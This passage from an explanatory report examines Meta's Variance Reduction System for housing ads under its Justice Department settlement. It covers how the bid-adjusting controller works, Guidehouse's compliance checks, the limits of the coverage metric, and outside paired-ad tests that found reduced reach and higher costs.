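Chance has the opposite effect and can make fair delivery look unfair. If an ad had 300 impressions and a baseline split evenly between men and women, and a coin toss decided whether a man or a woman got each impression, the ad's variance would still exceed 5% about 7% of the time.

A more basic objection is that the formula counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each receive 100 impressions, so the variance is zero against an even baseline, even though 100 times as many men saw the ad. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

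Meta calls impressions "a rational level to consider" but does not explain why it preferred them to reach. Its agreement with the government had already defined the task in terms of impressions, and Meta's auction allocates them one at a time. The example is deliberately extreme and is not evidence that Meta delivers ads this way. But it shows that a low variance does not prove that equal numbers of people heard about a home, which is closer to what the Fair Housing Act is meant to protect.

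### Changing who wins the auction

To reduce an ad's variance, Meta changes the ad's total value, the score that decides the auction for each impression:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance of a click or other response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a housing ad has a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.11, and it loses to a rival at 0.12. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.13 and the housing ad wins:

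2 × 1.2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.13

Any multiplier above 1.1 would have been enough, but Timmaraju and colleagues used one fixed multiplier for every increase instead of calculating a new one for each auction. They chose it based on past auctions so that it would lift a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time. In a second version of the system, they also lowered bids, using a multiplier that would send an ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

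Meta already had a tool for this. It uses a similar multiplier for pacing, which, as Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains, keeps a campaign from spending its whole budget in a few days. Adjusting bids also let Meta correct the results without rebuilding its prediction models. Those models still influence the auction, however, so the VRS has to keep pushing against any skew they create. (Meta says it has separately tried to remove inputs that identify protected traits from the models that deliver housing ads.)

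Advertisers cannot see the adjustments. Meta says a higher multiplier does not necessarily change what advertisers pay, since the price also depends on competing ads. Outside researchers later tested the adjustments' effect on cost.

### How the controller works

A machine-learning model, which Meta calls the controller, determines when to adjust a bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user's past activity and a signal showing which groups the ad has over-served or under-served so far. It does not receive the size of the gap or the user's sex or race.

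The summaries come from a model that predicts ad clicks. Meta excludes inputs that directly contain protected traits or derive from them, but acknowledges that the summaries probably still correlate with those traits. The controller needs that correlation to choose whose auctions to adjust. The VRS therefore reduces skew with the same kind of information that kept Special Ad Audience skewed. Using the traits directly would be more precise, but Meta cites privacy concerns and notes that the law may not allow it, even to reduce skew.

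Timmaraju and colleagues trained the controller in a simulator that reran logged auctions and raised bids at random. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. They grouped the resulting impressions into episodes of *k*. The reward for each episode was the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups. If an ad had under-served women, and 9 of the next 15 impressions went to women and 6 to men, the reward was 9 − 6 = 3, before noise.

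That total does not show which of the 15 impressions went to women. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to score each impression so that the scores in an episode added up to its reward. With enough episodes, the network can learn which kinds of users tend to raise the reward. The researchers also added a copy of every episode with the over-served and under-served groups swapped, so that the controller would not learn to favor one group by default.

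Once an ad is live, Meta measures its audience after every *k* impressions and starts adjusting bids only after the first measurement. In Meta's example, *k* is 15, so the system measures the audience 1,000 times for an ad with 15,000 impressions but only 10 times for an ad with 150. A smaller *k* would help small ads but weaken the privacy protection.

The system uses one controller for sex and another for race, and it raises a bid only if both indicate an increase. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too many White users, and the next user is a White woman. The two controllers would ideally disagree, so the bid for her would not go up. In the version that also lowers bids, any bid that is not raised is lowered, so the ad would become less likely to reach her even though it has reached too few women.

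### Meta's test results

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then in a two-week live experiment. They measured the share of ads that had at least 300 impressions and a variance above 10%, both with and without the VRS. The table gives the percentage reduction in that share.

| Version | Simulation: sex | Simulation: race | Live test: sex | Live test: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
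| Raises bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

Lowering bids helped in every comparison. The live results were weaker than the simulated ones, and the researchers attributed this to the demands of running the system at scale and to a simulator that did not fully reproduce real auctions. Differences by race were consistently harder to correct than differences by sex, perhaps because race involves four groups and is estimated.

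These improvements are substantial but relative, and the researchers did not publish the starting figures, so readers cannot tell how many ads remained above the threshold. If 20% of ads had started above the threshold for race, for example, a 54% reduction would have left about 9% above it. The researchers also measured success with the same kind of race estimates they had used to train the controller, so the test could not reveal errors in those estimates.

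### Beyond US housing ads

Meta later extended the VRS voluntarily. On 26 October 2023, Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the system was running for US employment and credit ads and would cover housing and employment ads in Canada by the end of that month. The targets Meta had agreed with the Justice Department did not apply to these extensions. The Canadian version may have been narrower, since Meta had said in January that it could estimate race only in the United States.

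Meta had also planned to balance audiences by age, divided at 40, which would matter especially for job ads. Austin's updates that year do not mention age.

In January 2025 Meta replaced its US credit category with a broader one for financial products and services. Imana and colleagues expected this change to extend the VRS to insurance and other financial ads. Meta's developer guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, lists the new category's targeting limits but does not mention the VRS, so it is unclear whether this happened.

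## How compliance was checked and what outside tests found

The Justice Department and Meta measured the success of the VRS by coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a set threshold. In January 2023 they agreed on eight minimum levels of coverage, called the compliance metrics. There is one for each combination of characteristic (sex or estimated race), variance threshold (5% or 10%), and number of impressions (at least 300 or more than 1,000).

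The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed at their December level. The table compares those final targets with the latest published results, which Guidehouse reported in October 2024, and the earliest, which it reported in June 2023.

| Ads counted | Variance limit | January–April 2023 | Final target | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
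| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

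For example, at least 81.0% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance by race of 10% or less, and 85.5% did. The agreement allowed the other 14.5% to be further from their baseline.

Meta met every target that applied in each of the five published periods. Its first results would have missed all eight final targets, but it improved quickly. According to Guidehouse, by August 2023 it had reached the levels due in December. A year later the results for sex were about the same, while those for race had kept rising. Among the larger ads, the share within 5% by race rose from 61.6% to 68.8%, above the final target of 61.0%.

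The figures are not exactly comparable over time. In 2023 Meta counted only ads that started and finished within a four-month period, but from 2024 it counted every ad that finished in the period, whenever it had started. No result moved by as much as one percentage point when the rule changed, so the change probably explains little of the trend. The figures also begin on 10 January 2023, when the VRS was already due to be running, so they can't show what coverage would have been without it.

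### How Guidehouse checked the figures

For each ad that counted toward the targets, Meta gave the Reviewer, Guidehouse, one row of data with a scrambled ID, the ad's dates, Meta's own variance figures, and the number of impressions per group for both the baseline and the ad. Guidehouse recalculated every ad's variance, calculated coverage, and compared its results with Meta's. In all five reports, the difference was 0.0% on all eight measures. This match rules out errors in Meta's final arithmetic, but it is not evidence that the totals were right, because both sides applied the same formula to the same totals.

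Guidehouse used synthetic data to test the steps that produce the totals. By 2024 its dataset had 10 million users, with surnames and locations drawn from census figures, and 10,000 housing ads. Meta ran this data through its sampling and race estimates 30 times, and Guidehouse processed the same data separately. Their counts for each racial group differed by no more than about 0.02%, so Meta had evidently programmed the method correctly.

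These tests also exposed a fault in how Meta samples an ad's eligible audience. Meta expects each sample to return at least 75% of the users it requests, but in late 2023 about one sample in ten fell short. The software was supposed to raise an alert if more than 1% of samples fell short within a day, but Meta found the problem while investigating the results of the synthetic test, according to Guidehouse. Meta replaced the faulty software on 16 January 2024.

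The fault mattered because Meta had exceeded one of its race targets by only 1.2 percentage points in that period (81.3% against 80.1%). Guidehouse calculated that the fault had inflated coverage by less than that, but it had data on sample sizes only from 24 November and had to extrapolate to the previous months. It also treated any sample of more than 385 users as large enough, since 385 gives a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is large when the stricter threshold is itself 5%, at least for an ad that ran for only a day or two. Over 99.7% of samples had at least 385 users.

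### Noise, race estimates and missing impressions

The random noise that Meta adds for privacy had a less predictable effect. In its 2023 test, on about 10,000 invented users, Guidehouse found that noise cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. In 30 runs on identical data, one ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The drop in coverage fits Meta's argument that noise raises measured variance on average and so works against the company. In the much larger 2024 dataset, though, noise raised coverage slightly, from 53.5% to 54.1%.

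Guidehouse determined that noise can make the results look better than they are if more ads fall just above a threshold than just below it, because random errors then push more ads below the threshold than above it. Real ads showed the opposite pattern, so the firm dismissed that possibility. Resetting negative counts to zero can have the same effect, and the firm gave no estimate of its size for real ads. In the synthetic data, the gain was about 0.6 points, well below the 3.7 points by which Meta beat the race target it came closest to missing that summer.

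Guidehouse also tried raising Meta's threshold for estimating race from 50% to 60%, the top of the range it considered good practice. In its 2023 dataset, with noise left out of both calculations, the change cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 12.9%. In its 2024 dataset, coverage fell only from 53.5% to 52.2% at the 5% threshold and rose from 78.1% to 80.5% at the 10% threshold. The 2024 test is the better guide because Guidehouse modeled its invented ads on real ones. Still, a two-point change would have mattered in late 2023, and Guidehouse could not repeat the test on real users.

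Meta leaves users of unstated sex out of the sex count. It leaves an impression out of the race count if it cannot estimate the user's ZIP area, if fewer than 100 adults live there, or if the ad's audience has fewer than ten people. Guidehouse found that total impressions differed by more than 20% between the two counts for about 1.7% of ads. When it treated all these ads as failures, along with those that had badly undersized samples, coverage fell by at most 0.8 points, to 83.0% against a target of 80.1%. This check is more convincing than the others because it doesn't depend on accepting Meta's choices as reasonable.

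In early 2024, Meta also left out some housing ads that advertisers had labeled as credit or job ads too. When Guidehouse included them, Meta still exceeded all eight targets.

### What the Reviewer could not see

Guidehouse never had records of individual users or impressions for real ads. Meta did not keep an ad's full eligible audience after sampling from it, because of data storage limits. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse also ran no test ads and received no information on costs. They conclude that it had little ability to confirm the impression counts or their breakdown by group. An error in how Meta recorded real impressions could therefore have gone undetected in all five reviews.

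AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, had raised similar concerns in 2023. According to Imana and colleagues' summary of its article, the group identified important gaps in the compliance reports, called for "adversarial audits" fully independent of Meta, and doubted that the VRS could scale to other areas where ads risk being biased.

The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and updated that December, well before the settlement was due to end. No later report can be found, so five more full reporting periods, from September 2024 to April 2026, have no published results. The agreement required the checks to continue, so they may well have taken place, but outsiders cannot tell whether Meta kept meeting its targets.

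### How coverage can mislead

Even an accurate coverage figure can give the wrong impression, because it counts every ad equally. Suppose nine housing ads have 1,000 impressions each and are within the threshold, while a tenth has 1,000,000 impressions and is outside it. Coverage is 90%, but the nine ads account for less than 1% of what users saw:

9,000 ÷ 1,009,000 ≈ 0.9%

Imana and colleagues estimated how far a platform could exploit a target that counts ads rather than impressions. They used about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes spending and impression data for such ads. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, most of them from a small number of large campaigns. A target of 81% lets Meta leave 19% of ads outside the threshold. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.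 The stricter threshold has a target of 61%, and the largest 39% of ads would account for 90.3% of impressions.

This simulation shows what the terms allow, not what Meta did. It also assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. The published results are weak evidence in Meta's favor, since coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that includes smaller ones. But they reveal little about ads with a million impressions. Imana and colleagues suggested setting separate targets for small and large ads, and having the Reviewer compare the sizes of the ads that pass and fail. The Reviewer already had each ad's impression count, so it could have reported the share of impressions within each threshold without new data from Meta.

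### An outside test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues also ran the first independent test of the VRS on live ads. Meta turns the system on when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with that label and once without, and compared who saw it. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires the label on them and may reject them without it.

The researchers chose six ads that they expected to reach uneven audiences or that concerned important services. The ads were for golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product and a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, in lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers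 tested each ad separately for race and for sex, on three different audiences, which made 36 pairs.

In all 18 tests for race, variance was above 10% without the housing label and below 10% with it. In 15 of those tests, variance with the label was below 5%. The results for sex are less informative because variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads.

The test is especially useful because it didn't rely on Meta's estimates of race. The researchers arranged their lists so that a viewer's location revealed the race recorded in the voter file, much as Ali and colleagues had done in 2019. Meta trained the VRS on estimates based on surname and place, but the test showed that it still reduced a gap measured by recorded race, which Guidehouse's checks could not have shown.

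The baseline is a weaker part of the design. Outsiders can't see the one Meta uses, so Imana and colleagues averaged the audiences of their own VRS ads, which gave 42% Black and 58% White. This is partly circular, because if the VRS had steered every ad toward the same wrong mix, the labeled ads would still have looked close to the baseline. The race figure has some outside support, since it is close to the Black share of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists.

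The two copies of each ad also went to separate lists so that they would not bid against each other. Rival advertisers may therefore have competed harder for one list than for the other, but because each test was repeated three times, this is unlikely to explain 18 results in the same direction. Tests with $20 campaigns also cannot show how the VRS treats the very large campaigns that coverage could leave out.

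### Fewer people at a higher price

Variance was lower, but on average the labeled ads also reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. Because the budgets were fixed, both figures measure the same effect. Meta had said that adjusting bids does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, but in this test advertisers reached fewer people for the same money.

The VRS may not be the only cause of the higher costs. Meta is also separately working to remove protected traits from its housing ad models, which could raise costs if it makes their predictions less accurate. The experiment compared ads with and without the label, so it did not isolate the effect of the bid adjustments.

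A fall in reach matters because the agreed targets set no minimum for an ad's total audience. Meta can therefore meet them by leveling down, which means closing a gap by giving the better-served group less while nobody else gains. For example, if an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, showing it to 200 fewer women makes the numbers equal, but no more men see it.

Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in the six tests of the hair product ad, where they expected the VRS to shift delivery away from Black users and women. In four tests, both groups saw the ad less. In another, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, but their conclusions did not change. The results are evidence that leveling down can happen, but six tests of one deliberately skewed ad cannot show how common it is among housing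 ads. The researchers suggested requiring the VRS not to reduce an ad's total impressions, or having Meta share the cost with advertisers.

### Job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues tested whether the VRS worked as well for job and credit ads, which have no agreed targets, by running the hair product ad under each label on three audiences. When the ad was labeled as housing, about 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. Under the job and credit labels, the figure was 55–60%, much closer to the 60–65% for the ad with no label, and variance stayed above 10%.

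The test used one ad, which was for neither a job nor a loan, so the result may not apply to actual job or loan ads. But the same ad met the housing standard when it was labeled as a housing ad, which suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where no court order set a target. Meta has not published targets for job or loan ads, so outsiders cannot tell whether this result fails the company's own standards.

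### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tested whether the loss of reach could be avoided. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and the researchers did not present the split as a finished solution. They used it to show that a simple, easily understood method did better than the VRS on reach and cost.

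The settlement's limits on targeting prevent a landlord from using this method on Meta. Running four campaigns that each exclude people by race and sex would also look much like the practice that led to the lawsuit, even if the campaigns together reached everyone.

The researchers propose that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the same kind of race estimates as the VRS. That would keep the targeting options away from landlords, but Meta would have to use estimated race to decide which campaign could reach each user. It designed the VRS to avoid doing this, partly for legal reasons. The method would also probably work less well than in the experiment, because the researchers knew each voter's recorded race, while Meta would have only estimates and would put some people in the wrong campaign.
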